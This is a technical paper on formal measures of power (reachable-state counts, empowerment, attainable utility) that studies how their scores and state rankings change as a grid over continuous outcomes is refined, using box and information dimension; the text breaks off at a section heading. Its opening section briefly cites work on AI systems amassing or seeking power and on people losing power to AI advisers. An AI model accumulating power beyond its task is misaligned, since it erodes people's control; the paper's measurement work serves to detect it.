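# Grid refinement and measures of power: which scores converge, and how the dimension of the reachable set changes rankings

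## Power measures, grids and the two quantities compared

A formal measure of power assigns each state of a system a number according to how much an agent in that state can bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. A state is the situation at one moment, and an outcome is the situation after a fixed length of time, called the horizon. A prisoner in a cell and a traveller at a railway junction may have the same physical and mental abilities, but a sensible measure gives the traveller the higher number.

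Early researchers looked for something that could guide an animal or a robot with no particular task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, start with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. More recently, the interest has come from AI safety. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, suggest using power measures to recognise an AI system that is amassing power and to track how much power people keep as such systems spread through institutions.

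A high power score for a state does not show that an agent will try to reach it. Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, against theorems meant to show that artificial agents will seek power. For example, money helps with many goals, but most people would not rob a bank to get it. The objection applies to predictions about behaviour, but anyone who wants to know whether people are losing control over their circumstances still needs a usable score.

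Researchers have not agreed on which score to use or what a good one must do. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies a person taking advice from an AI system, sets four conditions. The measure must not depend on a probability distribution over reward functions. It must track the ability to steer events rather than good luck. It must equal zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and it must allow subtraction, so that a loss of power can be expressed as a number. None of these conditions concerns how finely an observer distinguishes outcomes, yet in continuous systems that choice can determine which of two states scores higher.

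### Three families of measure

The simplest measures count the outcomes an agent can bring about from a given state within the horizon, which together form the reachable set. The score is the number of outcomes or, more often, its base-2 logarithm, which rises by one when the number doubles. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of such scores for a ten-by-ten maze in which the agent can step in four directions or stay put. With five steps, the scores run from 3.46 to 5.52, which means 11 reachable squares at the worst spot and 46 at the best. Unbounded open floor would give 61. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a related measure to discourage careless behaviour in robots. They compare how easily the agent can reach each state with how easily it could have reached that state from a baseline, such as the situation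 had it done nothing, and average the reductions over all states. A robot that shoves a box irretrievably into a corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so it receives a larger penalty than one that slides the box aside.

Empowerment accounts for chance and perception. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment* as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel, which is roughly how much information the agent's later sensor readings could carry about its choice of action. Outcomes that depend mostly on luck add little to the score, and differences that the sensors miss add nothing. In one of the early test worlds, the agent could push a box. When its sensors registered only its own position, every square scored the same. When they also registered the box, the squares near it scored higher, although the agent's abilities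 had not changed. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) accordingly describes the quantity as measuring the options both available and visible to an organism. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) used it to drive agents in a world of blocks, where agents with different bodies left behind recognisably different landscapes.

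Measures in the third family score what the agent could get. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define attainable utility as the best expected reward an agent can obtain from a state under a given reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to what may happen. A single reward function covers a single purpose, so a measure of general power has to combine many. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average over a distribution of reward functions and correct for the reward the agent receives just for starting where it is. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace rewards with goals that a person might have. They compute a discounted probability that the person would attain each goal on trying, then combine these probabilities into one score. For someone who can choose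 with certainty among k goals, the score is log₂ k, which is again the logarithm of a count.

The camps criticise one another. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals, and *Conservative Agency* calls it inappropriately sensitive to how the modeller encodes actions. Reward averages depend on somebody's choice of distribution, which the first condition in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* forbids. These disputes matter in practice even in small finite worlds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues scored randomly generated one-step environments by empowerment, by a goal-based measure and by a third quantity that lies between the two. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

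### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment rests on three older notions from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely results have 2 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none.

Now let A be the action and S the outcome. Knowing the action usually reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. What remains on average is the conditional entropy,

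H(S|A) = −Σₐ p(a) Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ p(s|a),

where p(s|a) is the probability of outcome s after action a. The reduction is the mutual information,

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

It is symmetric, so it also gives the number of bits that an observer of the outcome learns, on average, about the action.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, and a measure of what the agent could do should not depend on its habits. Channel capacity removes them by taking the most favourable frequencies:

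C = max I(A;S), over all distributions p(a).

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions in a given state to its later states or sensor readings. This capacity is the maximum mutual information between the two over all distributions of actions. The environment fixes the channel's probabilities, p(s|a). When the horizon is several steps, the usual method treats a whole sequence of actions as a single action. The maximising distribution serves only to score the state, with no assumption that the agent will follow it.

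Suppose each of four buttons lights its own lamp. If someone presses all four equally often, the outcome has an entropy of 2 bits. The button determines which lamp lights, so the conditional entropy of the outcome given the button is zero, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If someone instead presses the buttons with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the mutual information is only 1.75 bits. No frequencies give more than 2 bits, so the capacity is 2 bits.

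Next, we rewire the box so that two of the buttons light a red lamp and the other two light a green one. There are still four actions, but the outcome now has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and the capacity drops to 1 bit. An observer who sees red cannot tell which of two buttons was pressed.

In both cases the capacity equals the logarithm of the number of lamps the person can light, log₂ 4 in the first and log₂ 2 in the second. Salge and colleagues show in the 2013 survey that when every action has exactly one result and the number of possible results is finite, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so counting states and measuring information are equivalent.

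Chance makes the two quantities differ. If the earlier four lamps are arranged in a circle and a faulty circuit lights the right lamp half the time and its clockwise neighbour the other half, all four lamps can still light, so the logarithm of the count remains 2 bits. But even someone who knows which button was pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, so the capacity is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A person who wants to send a signal that nobody can misread has only two choices, because they must use two opposite buttons, whose pairs of lamps do not overlap.

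### Grids, cell size and the continuum limit

Positions, temperatures and the angles of a robot's joints can take infinitely many values, unlike the outcomes in the button and maze examples. Someone who can stand anywhere along a one-metre plank has infinitely many possible positions, and so does someone on a two-metre plank, so counting positions cannot distinguish them. Several of the definitions above are stated only for a finite world. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and Heitzig and Potham both work with finitely many states, and Krakovna and colleagues take an average by dividing by the number of states. Information theory has a continuous version that uses integrals instead of sums, but Salge and colleagues report in their 2013 survey that no general formula is known for the capacity of a continuous channel. They describe dividing the variables into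 bins as the most straightforward workaround.

A grid does this with equal cells. The cell size ε is the side length of a cell, which is the length of an interval if outcomes lie along a line, or the side of a square if they lie in a plane. Two outcomes in the same cell count as one. The cell count is the number of cells that the reachable set meets, which is finite if the set has limited extent. The formulas for entropy and capacity then apply unchanged, with cells in place of lamps.

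The drawback is that the answer now depends on where the grid lines fall. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the modeller rounds every position to the nearest whole number. An agent at 1.5 can move left to 1.3 or right to 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. An agent at 1.0 can move to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore appears to have a choice at 1.5 that it lacks at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. The difference would be real if the agent's own sensors rounded in this way. Otherwise it is an artefact of the grid.

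The natural remedy is refinement, which means replacing the grid by a finer one with a smaller ε. Cells of width 0.1 already cure the rounding example, since each possible move then ends in a cell of its own from either starting point. One may go on refining for as long as the computer holds out, and this raises the question whether the score is heading anywhere. Write P_ε(s) for the score of state s on a grid with cell size ε. The continuum limit is

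P(s) = lim P_ε(s), as ε goes to 0,

provided that a finite value of this kind exists. If it does, then for any tolerance, however strict, there is a cell size below which every grid gives a score within that tolerance of P(s). The modeller can stop there, and the choice of grid has ceased to matter.

Not every score has such a limit. Cell counts, for example, grow without bound for any reachable set with infinitely many points, whereas mutual information converges if there is enough noise. A score can also stay bounded without converging. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where this happens as the horizon grows, rather than as the grid is refined. The empowerment of one state alternates between different values for odd and even numbers of steps.

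### The line and the square

To illustrate the problem, we can ask which of two imaginary states gives an agent more power. In the line state, the agent can bring a marker to any point on a straight line 100 metres long. In the square state, it can bring the marker to any point in a square with sides of 1 metre. Both sets lie in the same plane and are covered by the same grid, and the line runs along one of the grid's axes. The agent has the same amount of time in both states, and every point takes the same effort to reach.

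There are reasons to rank either state higher. The ends of the line are 100 metres apart, while no two points of the square are more than about 1.4 metres apart. But the agent in the square state controls two coordinates independently, while the agent in the line state controls one.

Whether the line or the square occupies more cells depends on the cell size. With cells 1 metre wide, the line occupies 100 cells and the square occupies one. Halving the cell width doubles the line's count and quadruples the square's, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to 50.

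The ranking also depends on noise. Suppose gusts of wind push the marker up to half a metre off target in each direction. An observer who sees where it lands could still tell apart about a hundred targets spaced along the line, but only the four corners of the square. With much lighter gusts, the observer could tell apart far more targets in both places, and the line would not necessarily still rank above the square.

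Which state ranks higher also depends on the measure. The agent cannot earn a reward for moving the marker 50 metres away when it is in the square state, and it usually cannot earn one that requires particular values of both coordinates when it is in the line state. A large score on one measure also does not guarantee a large score on another. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that in continuous systems a state can have unlimited empowerment while leaving the agent almost no ability to adapt to a new reward.

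For any measure of power in a continuous system, we need to find out whether its scores have a continuum limit and whether its ranking of states stays the same as the grid is refined. The answer to one question does not settle the other. For example, the cell counts of a 100-metre line and a 50-metre line both grow without bound, but the longer line never has fewer cells than the shorter. Conversely, two scores may each converge to a finite value but still be in the wrong order on every grid coarse enough for a computer to handle.

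## How the count of reachable cells grows as the grid is refined

In a deterministic system, a state's score on a grid is the number of cells the agent can reach from that state, or the logarithm of that number. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extends this idea to noisy systems, informally describing empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that an agent's actions can produce.

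Researchers also count cells when they compare ways of training robots. *METRA* (2023) presents a method for training simulated robots to make varied movements without giving them a task. It measures success partly by counting the 1-by-1-unit squares of floor that a four-legged or humanoid robot enters. For HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that only moves forwards and backwards, it counts 1-unit stretches of track. If the cells were half as wide, the largest possible count would roughly double for HalfCheetah and quadruple for the others. That would have little effect on a comparison of two training methods on the same robot, but a large effect on a comparison between robots.

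### The counting law

A cell of side ε has length ε on a line, area ε² in a plane and volume ε³ in space. In d dimensions its size is ε^d, so a set of size V takes up about V/ε^d cells:

N(ε) ≈ V·ε^(−d).

Here N(ε) is the cell count, and V is a length if d = 1, an area if d = 2 and a volume if d = 3.

The formula is approximate because few sets fit a grid exactly. If we slide a 1-metre square slightly off the grid lines, it meets 11 × 11 = 121 cells of width 0.1, rather than 100. With cells of width 0.001, it meets 1,002,001 rather than 1,000,000, so the excess falls from 21 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The excess shrinks because the number of cells along the edge grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number inside grows in proportion to 1/ε².

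Taking logarithms gives

log N(ε) ≈ d·log(1/ε) + log V.

The graph of log N(ε) against log(1/ε) is a straight line with slope d. The size of the set affects only the line's height. Each halving of the cell size adds d bits to the score, log₂ N(ε), so neither the count nor its logarithm has a continuum limit if d is greater than zero.

The slope is the box dimension of the set. Its formal definition is

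d = lim log N(ε) / log(1/ε), as ε goes to 0,

if this limit exists. Falconer (2003), in *Alternative definitions of dimension*, dates the idea to the 1930s or earlier. As Stony Brook University's *Fractal Dimension* shows, the size drops out because log V stays fixed while log(1/ε) grows without bound.

The ratio of log count to log(1/width) approaches the dimension very slowly as the cells shrink. A line 100 metres long occupies 100,000 cells of width 0.001 metres, so the ratio is log 100,000 / log 1,000, or 1.67, well above the line's true dimension of 1. The ratio would fall to 1.1 only with cells 10^(−20) metres wide, far smaller than a proton. The slope of log count against log(1/width) between two grids is much more informative. When the cell width falls from 0.01 to 0.001 metres, the line's count rises exactly tenfold, which gives a slope of 1. Falconer describes the same method for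 physical objects, which offer only a limited range of scales. The coastline of Britain has a dimension of about 1.2 when measured with dividers set at lengths between 20 metres and 200 kilometres.

### The line and the square on finer grids

In the running example, the line state has V = 100 and d = 1, so its count is 100/ε. The square state has V = 1 and d = 2, so its count is 1/ε². The table omits extra cells that the sets touch only at their edges.

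| Cell size ε (metres) | Cells in the line state | Cells in the square state | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | Line |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | Line |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Square |

The ranking flips at ε = 0.01. On any coarser grid the line state scores higher, and on any finer grid the square state does. For a set of size V₁ and dimension d₁ and another of size V₂ and higher dimension d₂, setting the two counts equal gives the cell size at which they cross:

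ε* = (V₂/V₁)^(1/(d₂ − d₁)).

However long the line is, the square has more cells once the grid is fine enough, but a longer line requires a finer grid. A line from the Earth to the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres long, has fewer cells than the 1-metre square once the cells are narrower than 2.6 nanometres, roughly the width of a strand of DNA. With cells 1 centimetre wide, the line has about 38 billion cells and the square has 10,000, so a modeller working at that scale would never see the order reverse.

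### Dimension first, size second

The flip follows from a general rule. Suppose set A has box dimension a, and set B has a larger box dimension b. Choose two numbers p and q such that a < p < q < b. By the definition of box dimension, every fine enough grid gives

N_A(ε) < ε^(−p) and N_B(ε) > ε^(−q).

Dividing the second by the first gives

N_B(ε) / N_A(ε) > (1/ε)^(q − p),

and the right-hand side grows without bound as ε shrinks. B therefore has more cells than A on every fine enough grid. The sizes of the sets do not appear in the proof, and affect only how fine the grid must be.

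If the two sets have the same dimension and both obey the counting law, the powers of ε cancel and the ratio of the counts tends to V_A/V_B. With base-2 logarithms, the difference between the scores of a 100-metre line and a 50-metre line therefore tends to 1 bit. A related score is the fraction of cells in a fixed region that an agent can reach. As the cells shrink, this fraction tends to a positive value for a robot that can move over part of a floor, but to zero for one confined to a track across it.

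On fine grids, counting reachable cells ranks states first by the dimension of their reachable sets. Size matters only between states whose reachable sets have the same dimension.

### Turning the grid

The line in the table runs along one of the grid's axes. At an angle θ to that axis, it enters a new cell whenever it crosses a vertical or a horizontal grid line, so its count is about

N(ε) ≈ 100·(|cos θ| + |sin θ|)/ε.

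At 45 degrees, this count is 41 per cent higher than in the table, and the cell width at which it equals the square's count falls from 1 centimetre to about 7 millimetres. Turning a fine grid hardly changes the square's count, because it affects only the cells along the square's edge.

Among sets of equal dimension, a smaller set can have the higher count. An 80-metre line at 45 degrees meets about 113/ε cells, while a 100-metre line along an axis meets 100/ε, so the shorter line scores higher on every fine grid. The ratio of counts is sure to match the ratio of sizes only if the sets have the full dimension of the space or are straight pieces lying in the same direction.

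Turning or shifting the grid does not change the slope. Falconer compares the grid count with the smallest number of sets of diameter ε that can cover the reachable set, which does not depend on the grid. In a plane, each covering set fits inside a block of nine cells, so the grid count is at most nine times that number. A similar argument gives a lower bound. Moving the grid can therefore change the count by at most a fixed factor. This changes log N(ε) by a bounded amount, which goes to zero as ε shrinks once it is divided by log(1/ε).

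### Controls, joints and horizon

The dimension of a reachable set depends first on how many things the agent can vary independently. Suppose an agent sets k dials once, and a small turn of a dial never moves the outcome by more than a fixed multiple of that turn. The reachable set then has dimension at most k. Falconer's reasoning is that if small sets cover the dial settings, the same number of sets can cover the outcomes, each larger by at most a fixed factor. The dimension can be lower than k, for example if two dials do the same thing.

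A robot arm on a table shows the difference between losing dimension and losing size. If the upper arm is 1 metre long and the forearm half a metre, the hand can reach every point of a ring around the shoulder. Halving the forearm's length would halve the ring's area, a loss of about 1 bit on any fine grid. Locking the elbow instead would confine the hand to a circle, and the loss in bits would grow with every refinement. Locking the shoulder as well would leave the hand only one reachable point.

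A longer horizon can also add dimensions to the reachable set. Suppose an agent moves exactly one unit per step, in any direction. After one step it can be anywhere on a circle of radius 1. Two steps in the same direction take it 2 units away, two in opposite directions return it to the start, and the angles in between give every distance from 0 to 2. The set reachable after two steps is therefore a disc of radius 2.

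The circle meets about 8/ε cells of width ε, and the disc meets about 4π/ε². With cells of width 0.01, the second step raises the count from about 800 to about 126,000, a gain of 7.3 bits. With cells of width 0.001, the gain is 10.6 bits. A third step enlarges the disc to radius 3 but cannot add a dimension, because the disc already has both dimensions of the plane. This step adds about 1.2 bits on every fine grid.

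For linear systems there is an exact rule, which Stanford University's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003) derives. In such a system the next state is

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),

where x is a list of n state variables, u is the list of control settings, and A and B are fixed matrices. Starting from zero, the agent can reach after t steps exactly those states that it can build from the columns of B, AB, and so on up to A^(t−1)B. The dimension is the number of independent columns among them. It may rise with each step, but it stops rising by step n.

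The state of a cart on rails consists of its position and velocity. If the agent chooses one constant push per second, the position and velocity after the first second are both proportional to that push, so the reachable set is a line. After two pushes, it is two-dimensional. Other systems never reach full dimension. One of the Stanford examples has two equal masses with a spring and a damper between them, and a control that pulls them together or pushes them apart. The state has four variables, but the reachable set has only two dimensions at any horizon, because an internal force cannot move the centre of mass.

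The dimension of the reachable set also depends on how the modeller divides up time. If the push on the cart can vary continuously, the reachable set is two-dimensional after any length of time, however short. With a horizon of one second, the same cart therefore has a two-dimensional reachable set if the model allows the push to change within that second, and a one-dimensional set if it doesn't.

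In nonlinear systems, the order in which an agent uses its controls can add dimensions to the reachable set. A driver has only a steering wheel and pedals but can manoeuvre a car into any nearby position and heading, which together form a three-dimensional set. Krener (1974), in *A Generalization of Chow's Theorem and the Bang-Bang Theorem*, proves that under quite general conditions the states accessible from a starting point lie on a smooth surface, which can have any number of dimensions, and fill some region of it. The dimension of the reachable set is then a whole number. In one of Krener's examples, a single control gives access to a three-dimensional region, although one of the three coordinates is time.

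The set of states a trained agent visits may have a lower dimension than the set it could reach. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, study agents controlled by a very wide two-layer neural network in an idealised deterministic setting. They prove that, over short times, the states these agents attain during training concentrate near a surface of dimension at most 2m + 1, where m is the number of action variables. This bound does not depend on the number of state variables. In four simulated robot tasks, the estimated dimension stayed below the bound.

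They also examined a linear system with a single control that can, with suitable timing, reach every point of its state space. They varied the number of state variables from 3 to 10 and ran 1,000 randomly chosen networks. The states attained had an estimated dimension of no more than 3. A count of the cells containing these states would grow more slowly than the count for the full reachable set, and could rank states differently on fine grids.

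### Thin, fractal and countable sets

A real guide rail leaves some play, so suppose the marker in the line state can also move sideways within a strip 1 centimetre wide. On grids coarser than that, the strip has as many reachable cells as the line. Once ε falls below 1 centimetre, its count grows like that of any two-dimensional set. The strip's area is 100 × 0.01 = 1 square metre, so it ties with the square on every finer grid instead of falling behind as the line does. With 1 millimetre of play, it would eventually have a tenth of the square's cells. The ranking on very fine grids can therefore depend on details that a modeller would normally leave out.

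Some reachable sets have a dimension that is not a whole number. The standard example is the Cantor set, what remains of the unit interval after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After k rounds there are 2^k pieces, each of length 3^(−k), so the box dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

*Robot's hand and expansions in non-integer bases* (Lai and Loreti, 2011) describes a robot finger with a similar structure. Each segment is shorter than the one before by a factor ρ and has two on-off controls, one to extend it and one to bend it. The first k segments allow at most 4^k positions, and all the later segments together can move the tip by at most a fixed multiple of ρ^(−k). The dimension is therefore at most log 4 / log ρ, which is 2/3 when ρ = 8. When ρ is close enough to 1, the finger can get arbitrarily close to every point of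 a disc, and the dimension is 2.

A finger with a fixed number of segments can reach only finitely many positions, so its count of reachable cells eventually stops growing as the grid is refined. With no limit on the number of segments, the tip can reach infinitely many positions, but they are countable, meaning they can be arranged in a numbered list. This set of positions has the same box dimension as the full fractal, because adding every point that a set comes arbitrarily close to does not change its box dimension.

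The fractions between 0 and 1 are a more extreme case. Every cell contains some of them, so they occupy as many cells as the whole interval and have a box dimension of 1. Their Hausdorff dimension, an older notion that allows covering sets of different sizes, is 0. Because the fractions are countable, we can list them and cover the first with an interval of length δ/2, the second with one of length δ/4, the third with one of length δ/8, and so on. The total length is δ, which can be as small as we like. The Hausdorff dimension is 0 because the same holds for the sum of the lengths raised to any fixed positive power.

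The box dimension seems the more sensible of the two as a measure of power here. An agent that can stop a marker at any rational fraction of a track's length can get as close as it likes to any point on the track, and it would be odd to say it has no more freedom than an agent stuck in one place. But under the box dimension, a countable set of extra options can reverse a ranking. If the agent in the line state could also reach every point of the square with rational coordinates, the box dimension of its reachable set would rise from 1 to 2.

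Falconer shows that the set 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has box dimension 1/2, even though every point except 0 is isolated. It occupies about 200 cells of width 0.0001. The set 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which has box dimension 0, occupies only 14.

Some sets have no box dimension because the slope never settles. One example is the set of decimals between 0 and 1 whose first digit after the point is zero, whose next two digits are free, whose next four are zero, whose next eight are free, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The ratio log N(ε) / log(1/ε) keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and values near 2/3. At ε = 10^(−3), this set has 100 cells and Falconer's set of dimension 1/2 has about 63. At 10^(−7) the counts are 100 and about 6,300, and at 10^(−15) they are 10 billion and about 63 million. The set with more cells keeps changing however fine the grid becomes.

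## When mutual information between actions and outcomes converges

As the grid becomes finer, the number of reachable cells keeps growing, and so does the uncertainty about which cell an outcome will land in. Mutual information is that uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. With enough noise, the growing parts of the two cancel, and the difference converges to a finite number of bits that doesn't depend on the grid.

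### The entropy of a rounded outcome

Suppose an outcome X has a probability density p(x), so that the chance of landing in a small region around x is about p(x) times the size of the region. In d dimensions, a cell therefore has a probability of about p(x)·ε^d. Write X_ε for the outcome rounded to its cell. Its entropy is the average of −log(p(x)·ε^d), which gives

H(X_ε) ≈ d·log(1/ε) + h(X), where h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

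The constant h(X) is the differential entropy, which is the entropy formula applied to a density. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative and depends on the units. An outcome spread evenly over 0.1 metres has a differential entropy of log₂ 0.1, or −3.32 bits. In centimetres the same spread is 10 units wide, so its differential entropy is log₂ 10, or +3.32 bits.

Rényi (1959) derived the expansion in *On the dimension and entropy of probability distributions*, although Kolmogorov had published similar formulas a year earlier. According to *Typicality for stratified measures* (2022), the error goes to zero as ε shrinks if h(X) is finite and the outcome has finite entropy when rounded to whole units. Ghourchian, Amini and Gohari (2017), in *How Compressible are Innovation Processes?*, quote an exact version for one dimension, in which H(X_ε) equals log(1/ε) plus the differential entropy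 of a histogram that approximates the density with bars one cell wide. The error in the expansion is therefore the difference between the histogram's differential entropy and h(X).

If the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere in a set of size V, then h(X) = log V, and the expansion becomes the counting law for log N(ε). Any other distribution over the same cells has lower entropy, so log N(ε) is an upper limit, and the entropy on a grid is always finite when the reachable set is bounded. If the range is unlimited, the entropy can be infinite even after rounding to whole numbers, as it is for a density Rényi constructed.

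The coefficient of log(1/ε) is the information dimension of the outcome:

d = lim H(X_ε) / log(1/ε), as ε goes to 0.

The information dimension can differ from the box dimension because it depends on how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a marker stays at its dock half the time and otherwise lands anywhere on a 1-metre track with equal probability. The set of possible positions has box dimension 1, but Ghourchian and colleagues' formula for such mixtures gives an information dimension of 1/2, the probability of the continuous part. On a grid of 1,024 cells, the logarithm of the number of reachable cells is 10 bits, while the entropy is about 6 bits. *Typicality for stratified measures* extends the formula to mixtures of lines, surfaces and solids. For example, an outcome that falls on a line half the time and in a square the other half has information dimension 1.5.

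At the other extreme, a discrete outcome with finite entropy has information dimension 0, as the machine-learning paper *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) notes in its review of Rényi's work. This holds even if the possible outcomes are all the fractions between 0 and 1, a set with box dimension 1.

For a line in a plane, the constant in the expansion depends on the position of the grid. If a line at 45 degrees passes through the corners of the cells, each cell contains a piece of length √2·ε, and the entropy is half a bit lower than for an equally long line along an axis. If the grid is then moved sideways by half a cell, the entropy is half a bit higher than for the line along an axis. Koliander, Pichler and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables*, object to Rényi's constant partly for this reason. Moving the grid does not affect the limit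 of the mutual information.

### How the growth cancels

Since H(A,S) = H(A) + H(S|A), another way to write the mutual information between action and outcome is

I(A;S) = H(A) + H(S) − H(A,S),

where H(A,S) is the entropy of the pair. If the modeller rounds both variables to cells of side ε, each of the three entropies grows at a rate set by its information dimension. The mutual information therefore has slope

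d_A + d_S − d_AS,

where d_AS is the information dimension of the pair.

In the line state, the action is the choice of a target. Without noise, the outcome equals the target, so the pairs (target, outcome) lie on a diagonal line in the plane, and the slope for mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If gusts spread the outcome over an interval around the target, the pairs fill a two-dimensional band, and the slope for mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

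| Case | d_A | d_S | d_AS | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, no noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Line, noise along the line | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Square, noise in one coordinate | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Square, noise in both coordinates | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Four buttons, noisy position on a line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The slopes cancel when the outcome has the same number of dimensions whether or not the action is known. The noise must therefore blur every coordinate of the outcome that the agent's choice could otherwise set exactly.

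The 100-metre line gives an example of this cancellation when the agent chooses its targets evenly and noise spreads each outcome evenly over 0.1 metres. With cells 1 millimetre wide, the target and the outcome each have 16.61 bits of entropy and the pair has 23.26 bits, so the mutual information is 9.96 bits. With cells a tenth as wide, the entropies rise to 19.93, 19.93 and 29.90 bits, but the mutual information is still 9.96 bits to two decimal places.

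If all three expansions hold and the slopes cancel, the limit is

I(A;S) = h(A) + h(S) − h(A,S) = h(S) − h(S|A).

The dependence on units also cancels. In the line example, h(S) is about 6.64 bits in metres and 13.29 bits in centimetres, while h(S|A) is about −3.32 bits in metres and 3.32 bits in centimetres. The difference is about 9.97 bits in either unit.

Down and Mediano (2024), in *A Logarithmic Decomposition and a Signed Measure Space for Entropy*, explain the contrast in terms of sets. They divide entropy into pieces, each associated with a group of two or more outcomes, and assign to each variable the pieces whose groups contain outcomes on which it takes different values. The mutual information of two variables is the sum of the pieces they share. As the grid gets finer, each variable gains pieces, but the sum of the shared pieces often stays bounded.

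A similar rule holds for individual points. *Mutual Dimension* (2014) measures information by the length of computer programs and defines the dimension shared by two points as the rate at which their mutual information grows with the number of binary digits. When the limits exist, this rate equals the sum of the two points' dimensions minus the dimension of the pair. It never exceeds the number of coordinates of either point. The slope for actions and outcomes is limited in a similar way, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. An agent with one dial gains at most one bit per halving of the cell size, however many coordinates the outcome has.

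### Exact conditions for a finite limit

A slope of zero rules out growth in proportion to log(1/ε), but slower growth could still be unbounded. Some variables have no information dimension. To settle these cases, we need a definition of mutual information that does not rely on the expansion.

If we divide the possible actions and the possible outcomes into finitely many regions of any shape, the formula for finite variables gives a number of bits. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate Correlation and Mixtures of Product Measures*, defines the mutual information of two arbitrary variables as the supremum of these numbers over all such partitions, which is the smallest value that none of them exceeds and may be infinite. Splitting a region never lowers the number, because anyone who knows which small region contains an outcome also knows which large one does.

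Dobrushin proved in 1959 that a sequence of partitions reaches the supremum if together they are fine enough to describe every measurable set, so there is no need to try every partition. A sequence of nested grids, in which each grid divides the cells of the one before and ε goes to zero, has this property. On such grids the mutual information never decreases, and it approaches I(A;S). If I(A;S) is finite, it is the continuum limit. The angle and position of the grid can affect how fast the mutual information increases, but not its limit.

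The score converges to the same limit when the grids do not nest, although it may fall at some steps. Lessa (2020), in *Entropy and dimension of disintegrations of stationary measures*, derives a corollary of Dobrushin's theorem that if a sequence of pairs of variables converges in distribution to (A,S), the limit inferior of their mutual information is at least I(A;S). This bound applies here because rounded actions and outcomes converge to the original ones as the cells shrink. Rounding also never raises the mutual information above I(A;S), so the limit is I(A;S).

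Another result from 1959, by Gelfand and Yaglom and by Perez, shows when this value is infinite. Compare the real system, in which the outcome follows from the action, with an imaginary one in which someone draws an action and an outcome independently, each with its usual frequencies. Suppose some set of pairs has positive probability in the real system and zero probability in the imaginary one. Then the mutual information is infinite. If there is no such set, then

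I(A;S) = E[log r(A,S)],

where E is the average over the real system, and r(a,s) is the ratio of the real probability density at the pair (a,s) to the imaginary one.

For the line, suppose the agent uses 1,000 targets spaced 0.1 metres apart, all equally often, and the noise spreads each outcome evenly over the 0.1 metres centred on its target. Given the target, the outcome has a density of 10 per metre. Averaged over all targets, it has a density of 1/100 per metre. The ratio of the two densities is 1,000 for every pair of target and outcome that can occur, so the mutual information is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits.

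If there is no noise and the agent spreads its targets continuously over the line, every pair of target and outcome lies on the diagonal. Independent draws would land there with probability zero, so the mutual information is infinite. It would still be infinite if the wind dropped completely on one attempt in a hundred. The pair would then have information dimension 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99, so the slope would be 2 − 1.99 = 0.01. The score would eventually gain one bit for every hundred halvings of the cell size, a factor of about 10³⁰, so it would appear to have converged on any grid that a computer could handle.

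The average of log r can also be infinite when the ratio exists everywhere. Suppose an agent can stop a marker exactly at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and chooses the nth point with a frequency proportional to 1/(n·log²(n+1)). These frequencies have a finite sum, but their entropy is infinite because the terms for large n shrink too slowly. Since there is no noise, the mutual information equals this entropy. The slope is still zero because the set of positions has box dimension 0.

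With ordinary additive noise on a track of limited length, the mutual information between targets and outcomes is always finite. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) shows that when a real-valued signal is sent through an additive-noise channel, the mutual information between the signal and what arrives is finite exactly when the signal has a finite information dimension. Any choice of targets on a bounded track meets this condition.

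### Lines and curves within a larger space

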